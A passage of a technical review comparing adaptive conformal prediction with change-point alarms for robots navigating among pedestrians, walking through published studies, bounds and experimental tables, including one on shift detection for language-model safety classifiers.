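These calculations favor the detector. If the shift comes after 1,000 quiet steps, a detector with the restarts described earlier, which keep the lifetime false-alarm guarantee, needs about 47 steps to detect the large shift and lets through about 14 excess misses, close to ACI's 20. If the detector uses only one error per pedestrian because successive errors are correlated, a precaution ACI doesn't need, the delay is 14 pedestrians instead of 1.4 seconds.

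### Gradual, brief and recurring shifts

If the errors double gradually over an hour instead of all at once, ACI still has about 20 excess misses in total, because its level falls by the same amount. But these misses are spread over 36,000 steps and barely change the miss rate. A detector given the exact course of the drift would raise an alarm after about five minutes, when the errors had grown by 8%. By then it would have let through more than 40 excess misses, compared with about five for ACI. Adaptation therefore works better when change is gradual, even if the final change is large.

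Neither method helps much with a brief shift. If the errors double for one second, a fixed set misses about four outcomes, and ACI misses about as many because it has hardly begun to adapt. The detector raises an alarm during that second only 41% of the time. A later alarm would stop the robot after conditions had returned to normal. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) treats a change as completely missed if the alarm comes after the permitted delay. Only a set that was already large enough reliably protects the robot from such a shift.

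Both methods incur misses each time a shift recurs. Suppose the errors double for one minute in every two. During each calm minute, ACI's level climbs back to about 0.095, so the next difficult minute again has nearly 20 excess misses. The miss rate alternates between about 13% and 7%, averaging 10%. The detector limits each difficult period to about six misses, but somebody has to decide when the robot may restart. The framework of Sinha and colleagues does not allow a return to normal operation after an alarm. If a shift comes back every evening, engineers would do better to include evenings in the calibration data.

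### How much the step size matters

The comparison depends heavily on γ, because ACI's excess misses are inversely proportional to it.

| Method | Excess misses, large shift | Excess misses, small shift |
|---|---|---|
| ACI, γ = 0.001 | about 99 | about 18 |
| ACI, γ = 0.005 | about 20 | about 4 |
| ACI, γ = 0.02 | about 5 | about 1 |
| ACI, γ = 0.05 | about 2 | less than 1 |
| Detector, 1% false-alarm level | about 4 | about 44 |

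After the large shift, the detector has fewer excess misses than ACI for any γ below about 0.023. After the small shift, ACI has fewer for any γ above about 0.0004. The usual value of 0.005 is well between these limits, so the conclusion that each method suits a different shift does not depend on the exact value of γ. It also depends little on the false-alarm level, because lowering that level to 0.1% makes both of the detector's delays only 50% longer.

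With γ = 0.05, ACI appears to do better on both shifts, but it does so by making its prediction sets infinite, as in the earlier eight-step example. The robot may then have to stop anyway, without a planned fallback.

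## What happened when adaptive sets were used to steer robots

ACI can output an infinite set to keep its average coverage on target, but a robot that must stay outside the sets then has nowhere to go. Robotics researchers found this problem in early tests of ACI, and many later designs try to avoid it.

### A drone dodging a frisbee

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues built a planner that needs no recorded calibration data (*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, 2022). The planner sets the size of its prediction sets from the errors it has made in the current run.

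The planner predicts an obstacle's position at each of the next several steps and keeps a separate radius for each step ahead. The error of a five-step prediction cannot be measured until five steps later, so the planner uses time-lagged errors. At each step, it compares the obstacle's actual position with the prediction it made five steps ago and uses the result to update the working level for five-step predictions. It updates the levels for the other prediction lengths in the same way.

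The radius for a new five-step prediction therefore comes from older five-step predictions. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that this would be strictly justified only if the errors were independent and identically distributed, which they are not. Their theorems use only the one-step predictions.

The planner then looks for the cheapest sequence of moves that stays outside all the sets, makes the first move, and plans again.

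The problem they set out to solve asks for safety with probability at least 1 − δ at every time step. Their final theorem gives something weaker. If the working level starts at δ, it says that

average over T steps of P(safe at that step) ≥ 1 − δ − (δ + γ)/(γT).

This is ACI's long-run bound again, applied to safety instead of coverage. Suppose a throw lasts two seconds, which is 40 steps for a drone that plans 20 times a second. With δ = 0.025 and γ = 0.005, the theorem guarantees an average safety probability of only 82.5%, so it allows seven unsafe steps per throw on average, when a single unsafe step is enough for the frisbee to hit the drone.

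The theorem also assumes that the planner finds a feasible plan at every step. To make this more likely, Dixit and colleagues replace the infinite set with one based on the largest error physically possible in a single step. If that physical limit is right, the set is still certain to contain the true value, but it can be too large to plan around.

The experiment consisted of 1,000 simulations at each of two target miss rates, with throws that varied in starting position, speed and spin. It compared the adaptive sets with sets from a bootstrap method and from a Kalman filter, which models the errors as following a bell curve.

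| Target miss rate | Sets | Runs with a feasible plan | Share of these that avoided the frisbee | Average closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Adaptive | 83.8% | 99.2% | 2.91 |
| 2.5% | Bootstrap | 87.4% | 100% | 14.2 |
| 2.5% | Kalman filter | 97.1% | 100% | 5.27 |
| 5% | Adaptive | 80.9% | 100% | 2.74 |
| 5% | Bootstrap | 90.3% | 100% | 4.97 |
| 5% | Kalman filter | 97.6% | 100% | 4.25 |

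At the 2.5% target, the adaptive planner had a feasible plan in 838 of 1,000 runs, and the frisbee hit the drone in about seven of those. The success rate leaves out the other 162 runs, so the overall hit rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 16.9%, depending on what happened in them. For the Kalman filter, the same calculation gives 0% to 2.9%.

The adaptive sets let the drone pass closer to the frisbee, so it made smaller detours. But they also left the drone without a plan more often than either alternative. Dixit and colleagues attribute this to sudden changes in the size of the sets when the step size is too large, and suggest adding a backup controller.

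### Adjusting the decision instead of the set

A prediction set can grow because of an error that has no bearing on what the robot should do. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, therefore drop the set and adjust the decision directly. Their method, the conformal controller, changes a number λ that determines how boldly the robot acts. After each step, the robot receives a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1, such as 1 if it came too close to someone and 0 otherwise. The rule is

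λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t),

where ε is the acceptable average loss and η is the step size. A costly step makes the robot more cautious, and a harmless one makes it slightly bolder.

ACI's proof relied on the infinite set, which always contains the true outcome. Lekeufack and colleagues replace this with a condition they call "eventually safe". There must be a cautious setting λ_safe and a number of steps K such that, whenever λ stays at or below λ_safe for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps is at most ε, whatever happens around the robot. ACI meets the condition with K = 1. A larger K suits a robot better, since even a very cautious one needs time to brake or turn.

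If λ starts no lower than λ_safe − η, their theorem says that after t ≥ K steps

average loss ≤ ε + ((λ_1 − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

As with ACI, adding up the updates shows that the average loss equals ε + (λ_1 − λ_{t+1})/(ηt), so the proof only has to show that λ never falls below a floor of λ_safe − Kη. Suppose it first does so at some step. Each update moves λ by at most η, so λ must have been below λ_safe throughout the previous K steps. The average loss over those steps was then at most ε, so λ cannot have fallen over them. It must therefore have already been below the floor K steps earlier, which is a contradiction.

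Suppose ε = 0.01, η = 0.05, the starting value is 1 above λ_safe, and K = 20, which gives the robot two seconds to get clear. The total loss on a 600-step crossing is then at most 6 + 20 + 20 = 46, so the robot could be too close to someone on 46 steps. The eventually safe condition is also hard to ensure in a crowd, because a person can walk into a robot that is standing still.

In another of their experiments, a simulated robot picks items off a conveyor belt and the controller sets the belt's speed. Limiting the average failure rate makes more sense here, because a dropped item usually does little harm and later successes make up for it. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the controller kept the average share of failed grasps within the 5% target while the robot still picked items quickly.

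The paper also describes a version that could cover a single episode. It chooses λ from n recorded cases so that the expected loss on the next case is at most ε, provided that the cases are exchangeable and more caution never increases the loss. If each case is a whole crossing and the loss is 1 for a collision, the probability of a collision on the next crossing is at most ε. This version needs as many recorded crossings as whole-episode calibration does, and it also requires working out how each crossing would have gone with a different λ. Lekeufack and colleagues did not test it.

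### A single crossing at Stanford

The robot experiment used a video from the Stanford Drone Dataset, a collection of overhead recordings of people on the university's campus. A simulated robot had to cross a busy area in the video, always with the same start and goal. The conformal controller adjusted how much weight the robot put on avoiding people, to keep its average distance from the nearest person at two metres or more. The ACI planner instead had to stay outside prediction sets with a target miss rate of 1%.

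| Planner | Step size | Time to goal | Average distance from nearest person | Closest distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | none | 8.6 s | 4.1 m | 0.16 m | yes |
| ACI | 0 | 27.2 s | 5.2 m | 0.08 m | yes |
| ACI | 0.01 | 26.7 s | 4.6 m | 0.80 m | yes |
| ACI | 0.1 | 24.7 s | 4.8 m | 0.79 m | yes |
| Conformal controller | 50 | 20.0 s | 3.3 m | 0.61 m | yes |
| Conformal controller | 100 | 17.4 s | 3.8 m | 1.14 m | no |
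| Conformal controller | 500 | 17.3 s | 4.0 m | 1.12 m | no |
| Conformal controller | 1,000 | 16.2 s | 3.6 m | 1.27 m | no |
| Always very cautious | none | never arrived | 6.3 m | 2.27 m | no |

The ACI planner collided at every step size tested, though one of these was zero, which means it did not adapt. The conformal controller collided at a step size of 50 but avoided collisions at 100 and above, and reached the goal faster than the ACI planner.

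The theorem guarantees only the average distance, and that average met the two-metre target in all nine runs. Even the planner that ignored people averaged 4.1 metres, though it came within 16 centimetres of somebody. With a step size of 50, the conformal controller averaged 3.3 metres and still collided. The larger step sizes seem to have worked because they made the robot react sooner when someone came near, and the two-metre target had little to do with it.

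Lekeufack and colleagues give two reasons for ACI's collisions. Sometimes the sets grew too slowly for the robot to swerve in time. At other times they grew so large that they left the robot no path, and people walked into it while it stood still. In one case, the robot stopped because of a wrong prediction about a pedestrian who was far away and not in its path.

But the people in the video could not see the simulated robot. Real pedestrians would usually walk around a stationary robot, so the test probably exaggerates the second problem. The test shows that a robot can collide with someone despite ACI's average coverage, but it covers only one scene, which is too few to estimate how often either method would lead to a collision.

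Huriot and Sibai (2024), in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, tested a related controller on the same video and one other. Their controller uses a control barrier function, which limits how fast the robot may approach a person and becomes stricter as the distance shrinks. The conformal variable tightens or loosens that limit. They state that their method bounds an average loss but does not guarantee collision avoidance.

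On the video that Lekeufack and colleagues used, adaptation reduced the number of frames with a collision from 13 to between two and six, depending on the setting. A robot with perfect knowledge of where everyone would go still had 11 such frames. Huriot and Sibai attribute a similar result on the other video to the robot's failure to follow its commanded speeds exactly, which no prediction set can correct. They also found that step sizes above 1 sometimes left the controller with no permitted command, much as in the frisbee simulations.

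### Safe 95% of the time

In *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) define their goal as an average from the start. Their simulated robot has uncertain information about its position on a grid. A shield blocks any move that could take the robot into one of the adaptive sets within the next three steps.

They tested it on three sets of recorded pedestrian movements, with 100 runs for each setting. In the busiest setting, with 200 pedestrians, the robot kept its required distance 89.5% of the time without a shield, 93.1% with a shield that treated the predictions as correct, and 95.1% with adaptive sets, which met the method's 95% target.

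The results look very different for whole runs. The robot was supposed to stay at least half a grid cell from people, but its closest distance in a run averaged only a quarter of a cell, with a standard deviation of 0.15 (assuming these distances are also in grid cells). With that average and spread, the robot must have come too close to someone in at least 70 of the 100 runs.

It is also unclear how much ACI contributed. The planner used the last 30 errors and a step size of 0.0008. At a working level of 0.05, the radius is the largest of those 30 errors. From that level, it would take about 24 misses in a row, or 363 successes, for ACI to change that choice. On a short trip, most of the adaptation would therefore come from new errors replacing old ones.

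### Making room for a plan

In one simulated test by Guo and colleagues, a robot had to cross a ten-metre square among eight people walking in different directions. With ACI's sets as strict limits, it reached its goal in only two of ten trials, because the sets repeatedly became infinite and left no feasible plan. With sets based on conformal PID control, it reached its goal in all ten trials and took about half as long, but it had a collision in two of them, compared with one for ACI. Ten trials are far too few to show which method was safer, so the only clear improvement is that the robot reached its goal more often.

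In the full system, the planner penalizes plans that enter the sets instead of forbidding them, so it can always return a plan. A separate check then accepts the plan only if it stays outside every set. Otherwise, the robot slows, turns or brakes. In the eight-person test, adding the check increased the robot's average closest distance from 52 to 56 centimetres and its travel time by about two seconds.

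Their guarantee is still a long-run average, and it becomes weak if there are often steps on which no action passes the check.

A simpler solution is to limit the size of the sets. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) replaces circles with ellipses, which can be longer in the direction where errors are larger. It then limits the size of the ellipses so that the robot can move, and acknowledges that this removes the coverage guarantee. In unfamiliar conditions, coverage sometimes fell below the 90% target, though the ellipses generally did better than circles.

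*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents two planners, only one of which has an episode guarantee. That planner computes the whole path in advance and, like the planner of Lindemann and colleagues, bounds the chance of any violation during the trip by adding up the permitted miss probabilities along the path. This bound also requires exchangeable data.

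Their second planner adapts as the robot moves, and its guarantee holds only on average. To keep finding paths, it accepts less confidence for positions further in the future, which it can revise before the robot reaches them. The published tests are illustrative runs with a few moving obstacles. In one, a planner without adaptive sets collided and the adaptive one did not, which is encouraging but is little evidence of how often either would collide.

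### Sets with a better shape

If a set has the wrong shape, making it large enough to cover the outcome also makes it cover a lot of empty space. *AdaptNC* (Tumu, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) addresses this by changing the score as well as the threshold. At regular intervals, it finds where recent errors have been most concentrated and draws a convex shape around that region. It gives more weight to new errors when the data seem to be changing quickly.

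Changing the shape makes the old threshold obsolete, which can cause a sudden change in coverage. The method therefore replays recent data as if the new shape had been in use all along, and takes the new threshold from this replay.

Tumu and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks of 6,000 steps each, with a target of 90%. In one, eight agents crossed a shared space and gradually began to react to each other from further away.

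| Method | Coverage | Average area of a set that covered the outcome | Standard deviation of coverage over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptNC | 90.0% | 13.1 m² | 4 points |
| AdaptNC without replay | 85.7% | 21.0 m² | 20 points |
| DtACI | 73.5% | 18.2 m² | 27 points |
| Split conformal | 6.0% | 0.5 m² | 10 points |

If misses were independent, coverage would have a standard deviation of three points, so AdaptNC's coverage was close to steady. On a drone with failing motors, AdaptNC's coverage had a standard deviation of nine points, but its sets had about a ninth of the area of DtACI's.

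DtACI's coverage on the crossing task was surprisingly poor. At 73.5%, it had almost 1,000 excess misses, while plain ACI with γ = 0.005 and a starting level of 0.1 could have had at most 21, or about 105 if each outcome arrived five steps late. The finite average area suggests that this version of DtACI never used infinite sets. If so, the comparison shows how adaptive sets behave without the infinite sets that their guarantee depends on.

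AdaptNC guarantees only long-run coverage, and only if the data eventually stabilize. The tests measured coverage and area without using the sets to steer anything, so they don't show whether smaller sets lead to fewer collisions.

### When caution changes the crowd

Most of these tests leave out the robot's effect on the people around it, even though its movements can help cause the errors that make it stop. Suppose the robot mispredicts a pedestrian's path and its circles grow. It slows down, so the person behind it steps aside and someone else cuts in front. The predictor forecast neither move, so the circles grow again. If they become infinite, the robot stops in the middle of the square and everyone has to walk around it.

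Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this an endogenous distribution shift, meaning one that the system itself causes. ACI's long-run average coverage guarantee still holds under this shift, but the guarantee from whole-episode calibration does not, because people who met a bolder robot are not exchangeable with people who meet a more cautious one.

Binny and Dixit address this by recalibrating after each change in the robot's behaviour, and they give conditions under which this process stabilises. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* also recalibrates repeatedly, but before the robot moves. It simulates how people would react to the current plan, recalculates the circles, revises the plan and repeats. This avoids collecting large amounts of data from real encounters, but the circles can only be as accurate as the simulated reactions.

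In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) prove a guarantee for each episode despite this feedback. They consider ACI's time-averaged guarantee undesirable for this purpose. Their robot follows one plan for a batch of episodes, and they record the largest prediction error in each episode. From these errors they calculate a radius q that would be large enough if the robot kept the same plan.

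The next plan will change how people move, so it needs a larger radius than q. They assume a known limit β on how far anyone's path can shift for a given change in the robot's commands. The new radius must then satisfy

new radius ≥ q + β × (largest change in the robot's commands).

The right-hand side depends on the new plan, which in turn depends on the new radius. If the plan changes smoothly with the radius, this circular problem has a simple solution. Let κ be the most that a one-metre change in the radius can shift people's paths, in metres, and suppose κ is below 1. When q is smaller than the old radius r, the new radius is

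(q + κr)/(1 + κ).

In the drone simulation, r was 8 metres, q was about 1.31 and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was about 3.8 metres. The robot therefore starts with a very large safety margin and reduces it in steps small enough to keep the guarantee. After five updates, the radius was close to one metre.

A simulation of a car and a pedestrian shows why the extra margin matters. The pedestrian moved away from the car, but the predictor did not account for this. The researchers ran 1,000 episodes for each plan and aimed for 90% coverage of the pedestrian's whole path. With the margin, coverage stayed at its target while the radius shrank to about 0.78 metres. When they recalibrated without the margin, coverage dropped almost to zero in the early rounds before recovering. Coverage was also close to zero with a fixed radius of about 0.54 metres, calibrated on a pedestrian who did not react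 to the car.

In the drone simulation, no method led to a collision, even without the margin. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so changes in the robot's plan had little effect on them.

A safety case needs this kind of guarantee, but the guarantee depends on assumptions that are hard to check with real people. The engineer must know how strongly people can react, start with a safe radius, and find a feasible plan every time. The formula also requires a lot of data when the permitted failure probability is small. For a limit of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, it requires about 1.5 million episodes for every change of plan.

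## Ways to combine adaptation with an alarm

After a shift, ACI brings its miss rate back to the target, which removes the evidence that a monitor of those misses would use to detect the shift. Adding such a monitor to ACI therefore doesn't provide the benefits of both methods.

### How adaptation hides a shift

Suppose the robot's prediction errors permanently grow by 20%, so a fixed 6-centimetre circle misses 20% of the time instead of 10%. A monitor uses the bet from before, which multiplies its wealth by 2.8 after a miss and by 0.8 after a success, and raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100. If errors are independent, the alarm comes after about 150 steps.

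If the robot adjusts its radius directly, with a step size of η = 0.5 centimetres, each excess miss adds half a centimetre, and the radius reaches the correct 7.2 centimetres after only about 2.4 excess misses. Each excess miss replaces a success, so it leaves the bettor with 2.8/0.8 = 3.5 times the wealth they would otherwise have had. Together, the excess misses raise the wealth about twentyfold, but the bettor also loses money steadily whenever the miss rate is normal. The monitor therefore usually won't raise an alarm, even if the errors never shrink again.

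*The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) proves a general version for the direct rule. If a lasting shift adds δ to every score, the total number of extra misses it causes differs from δ/η by at most one, regardless of the score distribution or how long the shift lasts. After these misses, the miss rate is back at α and the threshold is about δ higher. The same result holds approximately for ACI's working level.

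Slow drift is even harder to detect from the misses. Suppose fog gradually increases the errors by 6 centimetres over ten minutes, or c = 0.001 centimetres per step. The miss rate settles at α + c/η, which is 10.2%, and stays there however large the errors become.

With adaptation, evidence of a shift appears in the radius. Over any window, the number of excess misses equals the change in the radius divided by η. On stable data the radius stays within a narrow range, so the standard deviation of the miss rate over L steps shrinks like 1/L, much faster than the 1/√L of independent misses. A monitor that uses error bars for independent misses is therefore far too conservative. In the fog example, with an alarm at three standard deviations, it would need a window of about 200,000 steps, or more than five hours. With Atarmla's error bars and the bell-curve model, it would need only 2,300 steps,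 or just under four minutes. By then the radius has grown by 2.3 centimetres, so the engineer could have watched the radius instead.

Another remedy is to monitor something that ACI doesn't change. The robot can steer by its adaptive circle while its software either runs a test martingale on the raw scores or counts how often the original 6-centimetre circle would have missed. The martingale then keeps its false-alarm guarantee for exchangeable scores, and ACI keeps its bound on excess misses for any data. But people's reactions to the adaptive circle may stop the scores from being exchangeable.

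One limit applies whatever the monitor watches. Atarmla shows that if a monitor must tolerate any harmless drift of up to 1 millimetre per minute, with a false-alarm probability of at most 1%, some harmful drifts of up to 2 millimetres per minute are practically undetectable. For instance, improving light might shrink the errors by 1 millimetre per minute while a failing camera increases them by 2 millimetres per minute. The recorded errors then grow by 1 millimetre per minute, as they would under a harmless drift that the monitor must tolerate. No test can tell the two cases apart from these data, however long it runs.

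### Detecting a change and recalibrating

Liang and colleagues' DriftOCP avoids masking by keeping its threshold fixed while it checks for a change. It works in rounds of 3 steps, then 9, then 27 and so on. In each round, the robot's radius is fixed at a value calculated from the previous round's errors. An alarm restarts the sequence with a three-step round, so errors from before the change soon stop affecting the radius. Without an alarm, the rounds keep getting longer and the radius becomes more precise.

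After each step, the detector examines every stretch of the current round that ends at that step. For a stretch of n steps, it computes

|number of misses − αn| / √n

and raises an alarm if any of these values exceeds a threshold σ. The scan over starting points matters because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the circle misses 10 times in the first 400 steps of a round, 30 fewer than expected, and then 35 times in the next 50, 30 more than expected. The count for the whole round looks perfect, but the last 50 steps give 30/√50, or 4.2.

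Liang and colleagues measure performance on drifting data by the gap between actual and target coverage given the past, summed over all steps. With N sudden changes in T steps, this sum is at most of order √((N + 1)T), ignoring logarithmic factors. For two changes in 10,000 steps, √30,000 is about 173, so the average gap would be less than two percentage points if the constant were 1. For gradual drift, the bound is of order √T + K^(1/3)T^(2/3), where K measures how far the distribution of the scores moves in total. Liang and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds, so no method that picks its threshold from past scores can have a better worst-case rate.

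The real constants are much larger. The theorem uses σ = 24√(ln 4τ), where τ is the step at which the round began. If no alarm has sounded, the ninth round begins at step 9,841, which makes σ about 78. Even if the circle missed at every step from then on, the alarm would take about 7,500 steps, more than twelve minutes, to sound.

The DriftOCP experiments used σ = 4 instead. At that setting, the doubled errors from earlier, which make the old circle miss 56% of the time, would cause an alarm after about 75 steps and 35 excess misses. The restart adds a few more, because the first new radius is the largest of just three errors and misses about a quarter of the time. ACI with γ = 0.005 has at most 21 excess misses if it starts at a level of 0.1, so DriftOCP is probably worse for a single crossing. Its advantage comes later, once its radius settles near the right value without jitter or infinite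 circles.

The experiments are consistent with this. Liang and colleagues simulated streams of 10,000 steps with sudden jumps in noise, a drifting mean, slowly growing noise or no change. ACI showed its usual trade-off between large and small step sizes. DriftOCP used the same threshold throughout and did about as well as ACI with the best step size for each stream.

All of these streams had independent observations, as the theorem requires. On the robot, a swerving pedestrian could cause enough misses in a row to trigger a false restart, which would replace a good radius with one computed from three errors. With independent data, the bound implies that long-run coverage approaches its target. However, ACI's guarantee for arbitrary data no longer holds, and the theorem gives no explicit limit on false alarms.

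*Certified Adaptive Refresh* recalibrates repeatedly while keeping its false-alarm guarantee. Each new configuration gets fresh calibration data, which are used to compute an upper bound on its miss rate, called the allowance. A betting test then checks whether the miss rate exceeds the allowance, and its wealth carries over from one configuration to the next. Since any allowance could be too low by chance, each recalibration uses up part of a fixed error budget. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most this budget plus the betting test's false-alarm level.

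The drawback is lower sensitivity. In one test with 100 fresh examples and a 10% target, the allowance was 17.5%, so an increase in the miss rate from 10% to 15% would not have counted as a failure. The fresh data still helped when the operator replaced a language model with a weaker one. Recalibrating on the new model's scores kept the average miss rate at 9.9%, whereas it rose to 16.4% with the old model's scores.

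### Preparing for changes that come back

Some changes, such as dusk, are predictable, but ACI has to adapt to them afresh each time. *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (Sun and Yu, 2025) introduces CPTC, a method with no alarm that avoids this by keeping a separate list of scores and a separate working level for each kind of condition. A model trained in advance estimates which condition currently applies. When that estimate is uncertain, CPTC combines the prediction sets for the most likely conditions.

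They compared CPTC with ACI on three simulated and three real datasets, with a target of 90%.

| Dataset | ACI coverage | ACI average width | CPTC coverage | CPTC average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, noisy observations | 89.8% | 3.85 | 90.2% | 3.71 |
| Bouncing ball, noisy motion | 89.4% | 2.27 | 90.5% | 1.76 |
| Three-mode system | 89.9% | 6.40 | 95.0% | 2.45 |
| Road traffic | 90.0% | 27.8 | 92.4% | 7.9 |
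| Electricity demand | 89.8% | 45.7 | 91.2% | 139.8 |
| Dancing bees | 86.3% | 4.79 | 92.6% | 0.79 |

Sun and Yu call a method invalid if its coverage is below 90%, which seems harsh when ACI's coverage was within 0.7 points of the target on five of the six datasets. The better argument for CPTC is that its intervals were narrower on every dataset except electricity, where widths varied greatly between series. In an example from the electricity data, ACI's coverage was also too low at the switches between day and night, while CPTC's was steadier.

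CPTC doesn't depend much on accurate predictions of the condition. With half of the true labels corrupted in the simulated data, coverage hardly changed and the intervals became at most 11% wider. The guarantee is again for long-run average coverage, and it assumes that the conditions and their predictions behave stably in the long run. The method also needs enough data from each condition, so it offers little protection when a new condition, such as a football crowd, first occurs.

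### Adapting to mild shifts and stopping for severe ones

Suppose 5 of the robot's 100 recorded walks were by children, whose movements are harder to predict. The robot then moves to a square beside a school, where half the pedestrians are children. A standard test martingale would soon raise an alarm because large errors have become more common, even though the predictor is as accurate as before for children and for adults.

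*WATCH* adapts to such a change by weighting the old scores. Each child's score counts 0.5/0.05 = 10 times, and each adult's counts 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53 times, so that the old scores match the new mix. If children and adults still move as before, the p-values are uniform again and the bettor can't expect to profit. The same weights enlarge the circle to suit the new square. If the children later start to run about more, the p-values become too small and the alarm can still go off. The weights depend only on who is in the square, not on the errors, so they don't adjust to this second change as ACI would.

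In practice, the new mix is unknown, so a second martingale monitors the inputs alone. When it detects a change, a classifier starts learning to distinguish new inputs from old ones, and its output provides the weights. Together, the two martingales also suggest what kind of shift has occurred.

| Input monitor | Main monitor | Suggested diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Change | No alarm | The inputs changed, and the weights can correct for it |
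| Change | Alarm | The inputs changed too much to correct for |
| No change | Alarm | The relation between inputs and outcomes changed |

This diagnosis could be wrong if the inputs and their relation to the outcomes change together, since both monitors would then react as in the second row.

The usual limit on false alarms holds if the weights are exactly right and no observation depends on the order of the values before it, though it may depend on which values they were. Early versions of *WATCH* omitted the condition about order, and the current version gives a counterexample with three observations. In practice the weights are estimated, and how this affects the guarantee is an open problem. An alarm may therefore result only from poor estimates. The coverage of the reweighted sets also depends on the weights.

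On medical spending data, a simulated change in the mix of patients made predictions easier. The standard martingale still raised an alarm, while *WATCH*'s method narrowed its intervals, kept coverage at the target and raised no alarm. In a test with brightened photographs, *WATCH*'s method raised an alarm only at the most severe of three levels of brightening.

In tests on three datasets where the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, the new method raised an alarm an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations after the change, with a lifetime false-alarm limit of 1%. The harm test of Podkopaev and Ramdas took 537, 603 and 803. A standard martingale was as fast as the new method, so the benefit of the weights is fewer unnecessary alarms. With restarts and an average run length of 20,000, the new method's advantage over the harm test was small on one dataset and absent on another. Even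 the fastest of these alarms would come too late to protect an individual crossing, because the robot would on average have to meet more than 100 pedestrians first.

### When reweighting fails

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) shows what can go wrong with estimated weights. It studies safety classifiers, which decide whether a prompt to a language model is harmful, and tests detection in 800 configurations combining four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window lengths and 20 random repetitions. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety rules). The monitor compared the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a frozen sample from the start of the stream, so nothing could mask the change.

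In 86.8% of configurations, the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change caused no alarm. All the failures were false alarms, since every shifted stream eventually set off the monitor. With the shorter window, the average delay was about 40 prompts, and the longest was 94, for Meta's Llama Guard 3 on prompts in Singlish. The false-alarm rate was between 2% and 9.5% per stream, depending on the classifier. For one classifier, a more varied mix of harmless prompts raised it from 4.3% to 23.4%. These results don't show that the monitor detects falling accuracy, because the old prompts were harmless and the new ones mostly harmful, so even a perfect classifier's scores would have changed.

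The adaptation step targeted 90% coverage, using weights much like those in *WATCH*. Leong tested this step separately from the detector. With paraphrased prompts, it substantially helped only one of the four classifiers.

| Classifier | Coverage before the shift | Coverage after | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
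| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

A second model estimated the weights by learning to distinguish old prompts from new ones, using 768 to 4,096 numbers from inside the safety classifier for each prompt. With only a few hundred prompts, it could separate the two groups perfectly, so every old prompt looked completely unlike the new ones and its score received the minimum weight of 0.1. Because all the old scores had equal weight, the reweighting had almost no effect.

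Part of the cause is overfitting. When Leong split a single group of prompts at random, a model using Text-Moderation's numbers distinguished the halves with 94% accuracy on its training data but did no better than chance on other prompts. DeBERTa's weights did not collapse in this control. For the two larger classifiers, compressing the numbers to 32 per prompt made the weights informative again. Coverage on jailbreak prompts rose from about 56% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers per prompt, the weights for both classifiers collapsed again.

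Even good weights can't guarantee coverage here, because the calibration examples were all harmless and the new ones were all harmful. No weighting could make harmless examples representative of harmful ones. The detector's false-alarm rates are also measurements on streams of a fixed length, not guarantees.

Perfect separation could also disable the alarm in *WATCH*. Its p-value includes the new observation, with its own weight. If that weight made up nearly all of the total, the p-value would be little more than the random number used to break ties, and betting on it would give no evidence of a shift. The matching prediction set would usually have to be infinite. *WATCH* did raise alarms for extreme shifts in its published tests, so this failure may be rare, but it suggests that the size of the prediction set should also be able to trigger a stop for the robot.

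### Treating an unusable set as a signal to stop

A third design runs ACI normally and starts the fallback when ACI's prediction sets can no longer support a decision. This design is an inference from how ACI works, and none of the studies described here tests it as a stopping rule.

The reasoning of Gibbs and Candès supports stopping when the working level reaches zero. If the calibration scores still cover most of the new score distribution, some working level between 0 and 1 should give roughly the right coverage, and ACI searches for that level. A level of zero is therefore a sign that the old scores no longer cover the new ones. The next circle would also leave the robot no permitted position, so it may as well begin a planned stop.

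With γ = 0.005, the level falls from 0.1 to zero after 20 more misses than the target rate allows. If errors double in size and the calibration list is long and fixed, this takes about 60 steps, or six seconds. If errors grow by only 20%, a level of about 0.036 restores the target miss rate, so the robot usually adapts and continues. A larger step size stops the robot sooner but makes false stops more likely, as the table shows for α = 0.1.

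| Step size γ | Excess misses before the level falls from 0.1 to zero | Distance to zero, in standard deviations of the level on stable data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 20 | 6.7 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 2.1 |

With γ = 0.05, the robot would keep stopping for no reason. With γ = 0.005, it would almost never do so, but 20 excess misses could be too many. The engineer should also cap the level at 0.1, so that a period with few misses cannot delay the stop.

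If the engineer keeps refreshing the calibration list, the level can stay near 0.1 while the circle grows, so the radius is a better signal than the level. The robot could stop when the radius passes the largest value that still leaves it room to move. Under the direct rule with η = 0.5 centimetres, the radius grows from 6 to 12 centimetres after 12 excess misses, and to 50 centimetres after 88. The radius also works as a signal for slow drift. In the fog example, it would reach 12 centimetres after about ten minutes, although the miss rate never settles above 10.2%.

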